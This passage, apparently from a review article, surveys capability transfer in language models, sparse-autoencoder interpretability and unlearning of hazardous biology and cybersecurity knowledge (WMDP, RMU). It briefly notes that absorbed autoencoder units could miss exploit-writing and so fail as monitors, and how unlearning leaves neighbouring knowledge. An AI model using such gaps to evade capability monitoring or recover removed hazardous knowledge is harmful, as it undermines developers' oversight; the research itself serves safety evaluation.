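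Training on problems that used the same method led to higher scores than training on problems from the same topic in all 20 comparisons, by 10.8 points on average. The same was true of all 20 comparisons in a second experiment with number theory and geometry, where the average difference was 14.3 points. Each group served once as the same-method source and once as the same-topic source, so a group with unusually good examples couldn't produce the average difference. Similar wording couldn't explain it either, because problems on the same topic resembled each other more. For the Qwen model, training on the same topic with a different method lowered scores by 6.3 points on average in the first experiment.

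This is strong evidence that topic is a poor guide to transfer, at least for small models and synthetic problems. It is slightly weaker evidence about reasoning, because problems that share a method may also ask the same kind of question. The second experiment included pigeonhole problems, which often ask how many items guarantee a match. A model could learn to answer that question without understanding the method.

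*WOVEN* (2026) reports a similar result for models that work with images. It compares which tests each training set helped, after removing the benefit common to all the sets. Sets that taught the same kind of reasoning tended to help the same tests, with an average correlation of 0.32. Sets that showed the same type of action were no more alike in which tests they helped than sets with nothing in common (−0.22 and −0.23).

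Training on problems in one format may not help with problems in another, even when both can be solved by the same method. In *SATQuest* (2025), a model trained on logic problems in mathematical notation barely improved at equivalent problems told as stories or written in a machine-readable code. But *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) found that practice on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank versions of hard problems did carry over to the open-ended originals, especially when the easier version required the model to write more of the answer itself.

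Shared reasoning steps therefore seem to be the best of the three predictors of transfer, and domain the worst. Format matters mostly because it can hide real transfer or create a false appearance of it.

### Agents

Training on interactive tasks has carried over less to other tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models in one of five simulated environments at a time, including a web shop, a search engine and a household. The 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others, so *T* was about 0.08. For the 3-billion-parameter model, *T* was about 0.07.

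The pairs of tasks behind these averages differ widely. Training the larger model to answer questions with a search engine raised its shopping score by 18.5 points, more than the 14.9 it gained at search (*T* = 1.24). Xi and colleagues found that the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training on shopping raised the search score by only 2.1 points (*T* = 0.04).

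The larger model's shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 per cent after it was trained on BabyAI, a simple grid world that lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to dependence on that list. But the smaller model's score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 per cent after the same training, so the list can't be the whole explanation.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on one kind of task mostly lowered its performance on others. They used a Llama model that had already been trained on some of the task environments. Training it on household chores lowered its success at similar chores in a simulated laboratory from 18.0 to 10.0 per cent, while training it on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, lowered it only to 13.0 per cent. Realism and similar wording were therefore poor guides to how training on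 one task would affect another. Training on environments that gave the model more to read and required longer plans lowered performance less, but the researchers call this pattern indicative because they had only four environments.

They tested part of it by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model read. This improved total success in the unfamiliar environments in all six comparisons, by 6 to 43 per cent in relative terms. It usually reduced the loss from training without eliminating it.

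Controlled evidence is scarcer for large models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on a wide range of invented tasks, such as planning a trip within a complicated budget, substantially improved scores on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments were new to the model, while reinforcement learning on only programming and search did not. The variety of training tasks may therefore matter more than practice with tools, although nobody has shown that this holds for the strongest models of late 2026.

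### Learning the parts before the whole

Training on A may also make B learnable, even if it doesn't immediately raise the score on B. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrates this with an artificial task where the dependencies between skills are known exactly.

The task is based on parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Only some positions count, and the network must learn which ones from examples. In the string 101101, if subtask X counts positions 1 and 4, its answer is 0, because both bits are 1. If subtask Y counts positions 2 and 6, its answer is 1, because only one of those bits is 1. The composite task counts all four positions, which contain three ones, so its answer is 1. A network that already has the answers to X and Y can find this more easily by taking the parity of those two answers.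 Extra "control" bits at the start of the string show which subtasks are switched on.

In the main experiment, the strings had 64 task bits. Four subtasks used four positions each, and the composite used all 16. For each row of this table, Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks that differed only in their random starting point.

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Training examples | Networks that learned the composite |
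|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | The four parts and the whole | 27 of 40 |
| 2 | 128 | The whole only | 0 of 40 |
| 1 | 128 | The four parts and the whole | 19 of 40 |
| 1 | 361 | The four parts and the whole | 16 of 40 |

The networks in the second row failed even after two billion examples. Most of the 27 successful networks in the first row needed fewer than 200 million examples, only a fifth of which were of the composite task.

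Parity is hard to learn because knowing even 15 of the 16 relevant bits gives only a 50 per cent chance of the right answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the four parts, each using four bits, can combine their answers instead of finding all 16 positions at once.

Michaud and colleagues think the first layer computes the parts and the second combines them. Networks with one hidden layer learned more slowly and less often, even with as many parameters as the deeper ones, which partly supports this explanation. But the one-layer networks still did better than deeper networks trained only on the whole task, so broad training must also help in some other way.

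The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether effects this strong occur in realistic training. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The experiment shows that a narrow skill can depend on broader training, but it doesn't show that skill in hacking or biology does.

### Separate tasks in the same neurons

Michaud and colleagues next asked whether they could keep one skill and remove another. They trained networks on two families of parity tasks, each with three parts and a composite. The families used different positions, so neither helped in solving the other.

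The researchers measured how much removing each neuron changed a network's performance on the first composite. They then removed the least important neurons, retrained the network briefly, and repeated this until it could no longer recover 98 per cent accuracy on that task. Brief retraining on the second composite often brought back some of the second skill, which would have been gone by then if the two families had used separate neurons. How entangled the two skills were depended heavily on the network's random starting point, and in some networks pruning removed the second skill permanently.

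Two skills can therefore be entangled in one network and separable in another, even when both networks have the same design and training data, so the removal measure *R* depends on the network as well as the two tasks. Extra training on the first composite, with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero, allowed heavier pruning and left the second composite unrecoverable. In a small Llama model specialised for Python, however, removing neurons at random worked about as well after retraining as removing those that seemed least important for Python.

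### Do the parts add up by themselves?

The parity networks were trained on the whole task as well as its parts. *LogicSkills* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on only two parts of logical reasoning. The model's success rate rose from 8.3 to 95.0 per cent at translating sentences into logical notation, and from 0 to 23.0 per cent at constructing counterexamples. But its score at judging which conclusions followed from an argument fell by 15.3 points.

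Most of that fall occurred because the trained model often wrote a long derivation without choosing an answer. The share of responses with a definite choice fell from 97.3 to 61.0 per cent. Among those responses, accuracy fell only slightly, from 37.7 to 35.0 per cent. The model hadn't lost its ability to judge arguments, but the two new skills hadn't improved that ability either. Together with the parity experiment, this suggests that learning the component skills can make the combined skill much easier to learn, but doesn't automatically produce it.

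*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) models mathematically when language models can combine skills. In this theory, a model acquires an advanced skill only after learning all its prerequisites, and can combine two skills once they have appeared together often enough in its training text. The theory also assumes that if a model can combine skill 1 with skill 2, and skill 2 with skill 3, it can combine 1 with 3. As training data grows, small groups of linked skills join into one large group, and the model quite suddenly becomes able to combine most pairs. This sudden change depends on the assumption that combinations chain, which the logic experiment gives some reason to doubt.

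A flat list of capabilities leaves these dependencies out. Partway through training, a parity network may have learned all four parts and still do no better than chance on the composite. A network that has learned none of them gets the same score, but only the first is likely to learn the composite soon. A tester who wants to know how close a model is to learning a dangerous skill should therefore also test the skill's prerequisites and check how quickly the model learns the skill from a few examples. Developers who leave a skill out of training have the same problem, because a model that has learned all the prerequisites may need very little further training to acquire it.

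## Do the parts of a network line up with capabilities?

Michaud and colleagues found that two unrelated skills shared neurons in some of the parity networks they pruned but not in others. They could tell because they had designed the skills themselves. No comparable list of skills exists for a large language model, so researchers look for meaningful parts inside the network, then check whether those parts correspond to abilities such as arithmetic or recalling facts. If the match were good, researchers could use the parts to tell where one capability ends and another begins, regardless of how benchmarks are named.

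### Why single neurons are poor units

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A neuron is one position in such a list. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts rather than just one. Anthropic's interpretability researchers call this puzzling on their website, Transformer Circuits Thread, and describe toy models in which they can trace how it arises.

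The usual explanation is *superposition*, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In the standard model, a layer's activations are a weighted sum of directions:

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + *f*₃*w*₃ + …

Here *f*₁ is the strength of the first feature on the current input and *w*₁ is its direction. A list of 768 numbers allows at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. If there are more features, some of their directions must overlap, so a measurement of one feature also picks up traces of others.

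A network can store more than one feature in the same number with few errors if most features are absent most of the time. Suppose one number stores two features, each present in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the other. The network can add 1 when the first is present and subtract 1 when the second is. A positive number then means the first feature is present, and a negative number means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens in one input in 10,000. To read the number correctly, a decoder must treat positive and negative values differently. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

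Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores "written in French" along the direction (1, 1) and "mentions a dog" along (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, but the first neuron responds to both. With or without superposition, the natural unit is a direction across many neurons, and you will miss it if you look at neurons one at a time.

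### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers don't know a trained network's feature directions, so they have to estimate them. A popular tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activations *x* into a longer list *f*, and a decoder turns *f* back into an approximation *x̂*:

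*f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d*f* + *b*_d

The *W*s are tables of weights and the *b*s are constants. In the basic version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *f* belongs to one *unit* of the dictionary (most researchers say "latent"), and each column of *W*_d is that unit's direction. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the *m* units towards zero on any input. The directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by using longer directions and smaller activations.

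The two terms trade off against each other. If a feature of strength *s* lies exactly along one unit's direction and nothing else is present, a unit activation of *a* gives a loss of (*s* − *a*)² + λ*a*, which is smallest at *a* = *s* − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and features weaker than 0.1 disappear. With λ = 1, it comes out as 0.5, and features weaker than 0.5 disappear. Newer "TopK" designs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest activations, but someone has to choose *k*.

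Researchers also have to choose the size of the dictionary, and there is no natural stopping point in the reconstruction error. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, whose activations are 768 numbers long. Each increase in size reduced the error, from 2.72 with 768 units to 1.14 with 98,304. The average number of active units stayed between 35 and 44.

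### Splitting and absorption

A unit in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one, which researchers call *feature splitting*. For example, a unit for mathematical text may become separate units for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two units for words beginning with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. They don't consider this a serious problem, because both units are easy to identify and either level of detail could be useful. But because of splitting, the number of units doesn't show how many features a network has.

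*Feature absorption* is worse, because it makes a unit's apparent meaning wrong. In a dictionary of about 16,000 units for the model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It did fairly well, scoring 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, but it did not activate on the word "short". A unit specific to "short" activated instead and also carried the first-letter information. Deleting that unit had by far the largest effect on whether the model could name the first letter. Deleting it had little effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" direction from it.

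The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose feature 2 ("short") occurs only when feature 1 ("starts with S") does. Both have strength 1, and their directions *d*₁ and *d*₂ are at right angles. When both are present, the activations to reproduce are *d*₁ + *d*₂.

- **Two separate units** each have an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2λ.
- **One merged unit** has the direction (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/√2, where dividing by √2 keeps its length at 1. It needs an activation of √2, so the penalty is √2λ, or about 1.41λ.

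The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training favours the merged unit, which replaces two active units with one. The autoencoder also learns to keep the "starts with S" unit off whenever "short" appears. Training favours the merged unit in a TopK design too, since it takes one of the *k* places instead of two.

In a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the general feature was present in 25 per cent of inputs and the specific one in 5 per cent. Before multiplying by λ, the average penalty per input would be 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 with separate units and 0.20 + 0.05 × √2 = 0.27 with the merged unit. The autoencoder learned the merged unit, although this reduced the penalty by only about a tenth. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all of them.

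Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Larger dictionaries and stronger sparsity made it more common. Absorption could therefore make a single unit unreliable for monitoring an ability. For example, a unit that appears to track the writing of exploits might fail to activate on one common type of exploit because a more specific unit activates instead.

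### Neither complete nor atomic

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. A canonical set would be an excellent basis for dividing capabilities. They tested sparse autoencoders for completeness and atomicity, and the autoencoders failed both tests.

One study tested whether dictionaries were complete by "stitching" them together, adding units from a larger one to a smaller one. A new unit that lowers the combined dictionary's error supplies something the smaller one lacked, while one that raises it duplicates something already there. Units whose direction had a similarity below 0.7 to every unit in the smaller dictionary (where 1 means identical) tended to lower the error. Of the 1,536 units in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size. One of these responded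 to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

Bigger dictionaries have units that are less atomic, so enlarging the dictionary doesn't solve the problem. Imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six units would cover them, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine units can instead have one for every combination and activate only one at a time. This reduces the number of active units, as absorption does, but here neither feature implies the other.

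Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. This "meta-autoencoder" had 2,304 units and described each of the first autoencoder's 49,152 units using about four of its own. A unit for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original unit from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-units also resembled the units of ordinary autoencoders of a similar size.

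The decomposition explains only 55 per cent of the variance in the original directions, so the Einstein unit may well contain something specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues studied only two small language models and did not study very large dictionaries. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits the task.

### Repairs

Several newer designs are meant to prevent absorption. The *Matryoshka* autoencoder, from 2025, nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the activations by itself, which keeps general units from missing cases they should cover. OrtSAE, also from 2025, penalises units for pointing in similar directions.

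*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a penalty calculated over many inputs together. For each unit, it squares the activations across a batch of inputs, adds them up and takes the square root. In 100 inputs with the frequencies from the toy experiment, the general feature appears 25 times and the specific one five times. With separate units, the total penalty is √25 + √5 = 7.24. With absorption, the general unit is active 20 times at strength 1 and the merged unit five times at strength √2, so the total is √20 + √10 = 7.63. The penalty is now higher with the merged unit. The method applies the penalty only to units that point in similar directions, because otherwise it would also merge unrelated features.

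The table shows averages over five training runs on Gemma-2-2B. "Overlap" is the average similarity between a unit and its nearest neighbour. A fidelity of 1 would mean that replacing the activations with their reconstruction did not change the model's output.

| Autoencoder | Absorption rate | Overlap between units | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (TopK, averaged over a batch) | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
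| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.963 |

C2R cuts absorption by about two thirds with no loss of fidelity. Matryoshka cuts it by four fifths and loses very little fidelity in this comparison, so it may be better for someone who mainly cares about absorption.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy in explicitly. Each unit can have a parent, and is active only when its parent is. On GPT-2 Small this did about as well as Matryoshka on absorption and splitting, though many of its units were never active. Cao and colleagues also found that the usual way of identifying parents, by checking whether one unit is always active when another is, produces nonsense. By that test, a unit for words like "today" and "morning" was the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat". They therefore also require the parent's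 direction to help reconstruct the child's concept.

These repairs make units more trustworthy, but they don't determine how many units there should be. Cao and colleagues chose whether their tree had two or four layers, and Jin and colleagues chose a dictionary of 65,536 units. The standard absorption test also uses the first letters of words, where the correct hierarchy is known, and nobody has a known hierarchy to test against for hacking or biology.

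### When are two units the same?

A canonical set would also have to be unique, so two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points should find the same units. Checking this requires a definition of "the same". *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three definitions: having the same direction, being active on the same inputs, and having the same effect on the model's output. The paper proves that the first two can disagree completely. Two units can have identical directions and never be active together, or always be active together and have directions at right angles.

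They therefore allow units in two dictionaries to match partially. Each unit has a share of its dictionary's total "energy" (average squared activation), and an algorithm distributes this energy among the units of the other dictionary according to how often they are active together. In one pair of autoencoders for a tiny story-writing model, each dictionary had a unit for words such as "mom" and "dad". The algorithm assigned 98.75 per cent of the first unit's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of the second unit's energy, so whether the two are the same feature depends on which one you start from.

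The match also depends on the text. The same dictionaries disagreed about 2.6 per cent more on stories about families than on stories about animals, but this difference wasn't reliable in three larger models. More consistently, weakly used units matched worst. In the larger models, these units supplied 10 per cent of the energy on ordinary text but accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the total mismatch. Dangerous skills may also be rare in ordinary text, so the units related to them could be among the hardest to reproduce.

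### From features to abilities

Even a perfect dictionary of a network's features would not be a list of its capabilities. A unit that responds to algebra shows that the network recognises algebra, but a network can do that without being able to solve algebra problems. Finding the parts behind an ability requires comparing the network's internal activity across whole tasks.

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, did this for combinations of language and subject. They gave two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one general and one specialised in mathematics, the same 1,500 examples for each combination. For each combination, they ranked the network's *channels* (the individual output numbers of its components) by how much they differed between the two versions, and kept the top 1 per cent, or 17,505 channels.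 The table shows how much these sets of channels overlap.

| | English mathematics | Arabic mathematics | English science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic mathematics | 25.3% | | |
| English science | 67.6% | 31.3% | |
| Arabic science | 21.0% | 80.9% | 26.5% |

Random sets of channels would overlap by about 1 per cent. Mathematics and science in the same language share 68 to 81 per cent of their channels, while the same subject in two languages shares only about a quarter. Jin and colleagues conclude that the channels for different abilities are "naturally disentangled". That describes the two languages reasonably well, but not the two subjects. Going by these channels, it would be better to name the capabilities by language, as Arabic and English, than by subject.

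The results support only a limited conclusion, because the method finds where two models differ, which may not be what either model uses to solve a problem. The specialised version is worse than the general one at most languages other than English and Chinese, so many of the Arabic channels may reflect damage to its Arabic that would show up in any subject. The method would also miss parts that both versions use in the same way, including any shared machinery for reasoning. Even so, the overlap between languages is at least 20 times what chance would produce, which suggests that some parts serve both languages.

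There is some evidence that the channels matter. Copying only their parameters from one model to another, then briefly fine-tuning the second model, recovered abilities it had lost and worked better than fine-tuning alone. But the fine-tuning changed all the parameters, so we can't conclude from the recovery that the abilities were located in those channels.

### Separating memorised text from reasoning

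Removing part of a network is a more direct test. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 that let it recite passages from its training data. They sorted the components of its weights by *curvature*, which measures how sharply the model's error rises after a small change to the weights in a given direction.

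For any one memorised passage, the curvature is high in a few directions, since a small change along them can ruin the recitation. Those directions differ from passage to passage, so they look flat when averaged over a large sample, while directions that many texts depend on stand out. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 on one text and zero on 999 others averages 0.1, but a direction with a curvature of 1 on all 1,000 texts averages 1.

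Merullo and colleagues measured average curvature on about 20 million tokens. In three of the model's later layers, they kept the most curved components, enough to make up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. The share of memorised passages that the model recited word for word fell from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent, and on a separate set of famous quotations it fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. An earlier method, trained on examples of memorised text, reduced the share to 6.0 per cent for the passages but only to 60.0 per cent for the quotations. The curvature method therefore seems to have found something that different kinds of memorised text have in common.

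The effect on other tasks varied widely:

| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Recitation and logical reasoning are almost perfectly separate by the removal measure *R*, but recitation and arithmetic are not. The damage to arithmetic was quite specific. On one school problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and answered 220 instead of 260. Its score on harder mathematics questions fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its score on computer science questions from the same benchmark barely changed (26.1 and 26.3 per cent).

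The model may have memorised sums, as people memorise multiplication tables. Or it may calculate them with precise machinery that little else depends on, and which therefore looks flat on average. Merullo and colleagues leave both explanations open. Recall of facts shows a similar pattern. The edit hardly affected the most common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent. "Rarely used" may therefore describe the deleted components better than "memorised".

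Either way, the edit had different effects on skills that usually share a label. A mathematics benchmark tests both choosing a calculation and carrying it out, and the edit damaged the model's ability to calculate while leaving its ability to choose the calculation largely intact. The model also got worse at recalling facts but could still find them in a text, though both count as knowledge. The edit used no labels for any of these tasks, so the researchers' categories can't have produced the differences.

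### A division that depends on the grain

The results for OLMo-2 are the best evidence here that a network's internals can reveal real boundaries. But the tasks range fairly smoothly from logic to recitation, and where the boundary falls depends on the 60 per cent threshold and the choice of layers. Merullo and colleagues tried various settings and picked ones that suppressed memorised text. A stricter threshold might have put factual recall on the same side as recitation, and a looser one might have left arithmetic intact.

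Units and human categories may also fail to match for a mathematical reason. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs and compares it with the set of inputs that activates a unit. In a basic sparse autoencoder, a unit is active on all inputs on one side of a flat boundary. Requiring several units to be active at once can select a region with many sides, but never one with a hole in it. If the examples of one concept form a ring around the examples of another, no such combination of units can select the ring alone, however large the dictionary. Conversely, a unit that responds to both tigers and cars looks polysemantic but may be detecting a single pattern that people have no word for.

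So a network's internals don't seem to provide one privileged way to divide up its capabilities, at least with current methods. The division depends on the size of the dictionary, the text used for comparison and how much similarity counts as a match. Once someone has fixed those choices, the network determines the result, which can be surprising, so the divisions aren't arbitrary. Researchers can get a useful answer about whether arithmetic depends on the same parts as recitation, but not about how many capabilities the model has.

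## Can a capability be taken out of a trained model without harming its neighbours?

Merullo and colleagues' edit nearly stopped a model from reciting memorised text, but it also made the model worse at arithmetic, which they had not targeted. Developers have the same problem when they want to delete something dangerous from a trained model, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Training a new model without that material is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to change the existing one, an approach they call *unlearning*.

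An unlearning method normally uses two collections of text, a *forget set* of examples of what the model should lose and a *retain set* of material on which its performance should stay the same. The removal measure *R* expresses the damage to a neighbouring subject as the points lost on that subject divided by the points lost on the target.

### How one method works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the two most widely used tests of unlearning. WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy". The final version has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

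The same paper introduced a method called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text and holds them steady on harmless text. Training minimises

(average of ‖*M*(*t*) − *c***u**‖² over the forget set) + α × (average of ‖*M*(*t*) − *M*₀(*t*)‖² over the retain set)

Here *M*(*t*) is the list of activations at one chosen layer when the model reads token *t*, and *M*₀(*t*) is the same list in the original model. The direction **u** is random, has length 1 and stays fixed during training. The number *c* sets how large the scrambled activations should be, and α sets how much weight the retain set gets. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards those of a novice, but Li and colleagues found that the direction didn't matter. The method worked because it made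 the activations too large for later layers to process.

Both terms can reach zero if the model can produce different activations for the two kinds of text. If a hazardous token and a harmless one always produce identical activations, no value of α scrambles one and spares the other. Suppose those activations were originally (1, 2) and *c***u** is (6, 8). The best compromise is then (*c***u** + α*M*₀) ÷ (1 + α). With α = 1, both tokens end up at (3.5, 5), halfway to the scrambled target. With α = 9, both end up at (1.5, 2.6), close to where they started.

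The choice of texts therefore determines much of the outcome. For biology, Li and colleagues' forget set included the research papers behind the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from the code-sharing site GitHub and kept those that a language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive hacking content. They also collected harmless papers on general biology and harmless passages on programming as retain sets. But RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because similar text could teach the model what it was supposed to forget. They therefore used general Wikipedia articles as the retain set instead, and nothing in the formula specifically protected introductory virology or computer security.

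The table shows accuracy before and after RMU, in per cent, for three models. The ordinary subjects come from MMLU.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (target) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| WMDP cybersecurity (target) | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
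| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

For virology, *R* was 0.82 in Zephyr, 0.78 in Yi and 0.38 in Mixtral. For college biology it was between 0.03 and 0.15. The method's boundary therefore fell within biology, with introductory virology mostly on the hazardous side. In all three models, scores fell by more points on computer security than on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, partly because the WMDP scores started closer to the level of guessing.

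The overall MMLU score barely shows this, because virology is one of almost 60 subjects and wiping it out lowers the average by about half a point. Even so, *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) uses WMDP to measure what a model has lost and MMLU to measure what it has kept.

### Damage at different distances

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) replaced the single score for "everything else" with a curve. They extracted 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions and found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning to each. A language model then wrote questions about every article, 352,961 in all. For influenza B, the nearest articles cover other flu viruses. Articles on rhinoviruses are somewhat more distant, followed by those on herd immunity and DNA sequencing, and the topics are unrelated beyond about the 500th article.

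Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy always fell most near the target, and for nearly all the methods the loss shrank with distance from it. The loss shrank smoothly with one method, which trains the model to imitate a model ignorant of the subject. Two others caused large losses at every distance. The imitation method produced nearly the same curve of accuracy against distance in four families of models, so the researchers conclude that the curve depends mainly on the method.

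They also found that accuracy stayed much higher on the closest Wikipedia topics than on the WMDP questions, which they take as a sign that the methods suppress particular wordings rather than concepts. This can't fully explain RMU's results, because Li and colleagues never trained on the WMDP questions. They had also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr's accuracy fell about as much on these as on the public ones.

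Part of the gap may come from how Rinberg and colleagues made their questions. The correct answer is C in 44.1 per cent of them and B in another 37.6 per cent. A model that had forgotten everything and always answered C could therefore score 44 per cent on the neighbouring topics, compared with about 25 per cent on a test with evenly distributed answers. This bias makes a direct comparison with WMDP scores unreliable, though it doesn't explain the recovery with distance.

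In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) studied ordinary knowledge instead. They made 100 forget sets, each with 50 Wikipedia passages on one broad topic, and ran three unlearning methods on two models. They measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. The table shows results for a Llama model after gradient ascent, a crude method that trains the model to predict the forget set badly and uses no retain set. The two columns come from slightly different sets of runs.

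| Material | Perplexity after ÷ before | Drop in accuracy on questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 5.20 | 9.3 |
| Other passages on the same topic | 3.80 | 3.6 |
| Passages on other topics | 2.42 | 2.9 |

Measured by accuracy, *R* is 0.39 for the same topic and 0.31 for other topics, so the topic made little difference. Gradient ascent is close to a worst case. The other two methods raised perplexity on the forget set by at most 65 per cent, but their damage followed the same order.

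Su and colleagues could also partly predict the damage before unlearning. They turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaged the lists for each set. In the Llama model, the relation between the two averages alone had rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.60 with the actual damage. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found a similar pattern using the model's own activations, in which retained items closer to the forget set lost more.

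How much unlearning harms neighbouring knowledge can depend as much on the data as on the method. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) split the material from individual scientific papers into two forget sets and unlearned one at a time. Unlearning one set also harmed the other for some papers but not for others, and this pattern was consistent across algorithms. This is compatible with Rinberg and colleagues' result, because their curves average over hundreds of topics. Such curves can show how far a method's damage usually spreads, but not which neighbours it will affect.

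Even perfect unlearning could cause some loss, because a model that had never seen the forget set might also know less about neighbouring subjects. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), which studies image classifiers, therefore compares the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Suppose the original model scores 60 on a neighbouring subject, the retrained model 52 and the unlearned model 40. Of the 20 points lost, 8 were unavoidable and 12 were collateral damage. Retraining a large language model for this comparison is too expensive, so the spillover figures above include both kinds of loss.

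Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) cites three recent benchmarks, including one by Su and colleagues, as evidence that standard methods cannot easily suppress hazardous answers without harming closely related expertise.

### Switching off chosen features

RMU pushes every activation on hazardous text towards the same random target. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for doing this regardless of which features the hazardous text shares with harmless text. Sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of features, seem more precise because a researcher can choose which features to suppress.

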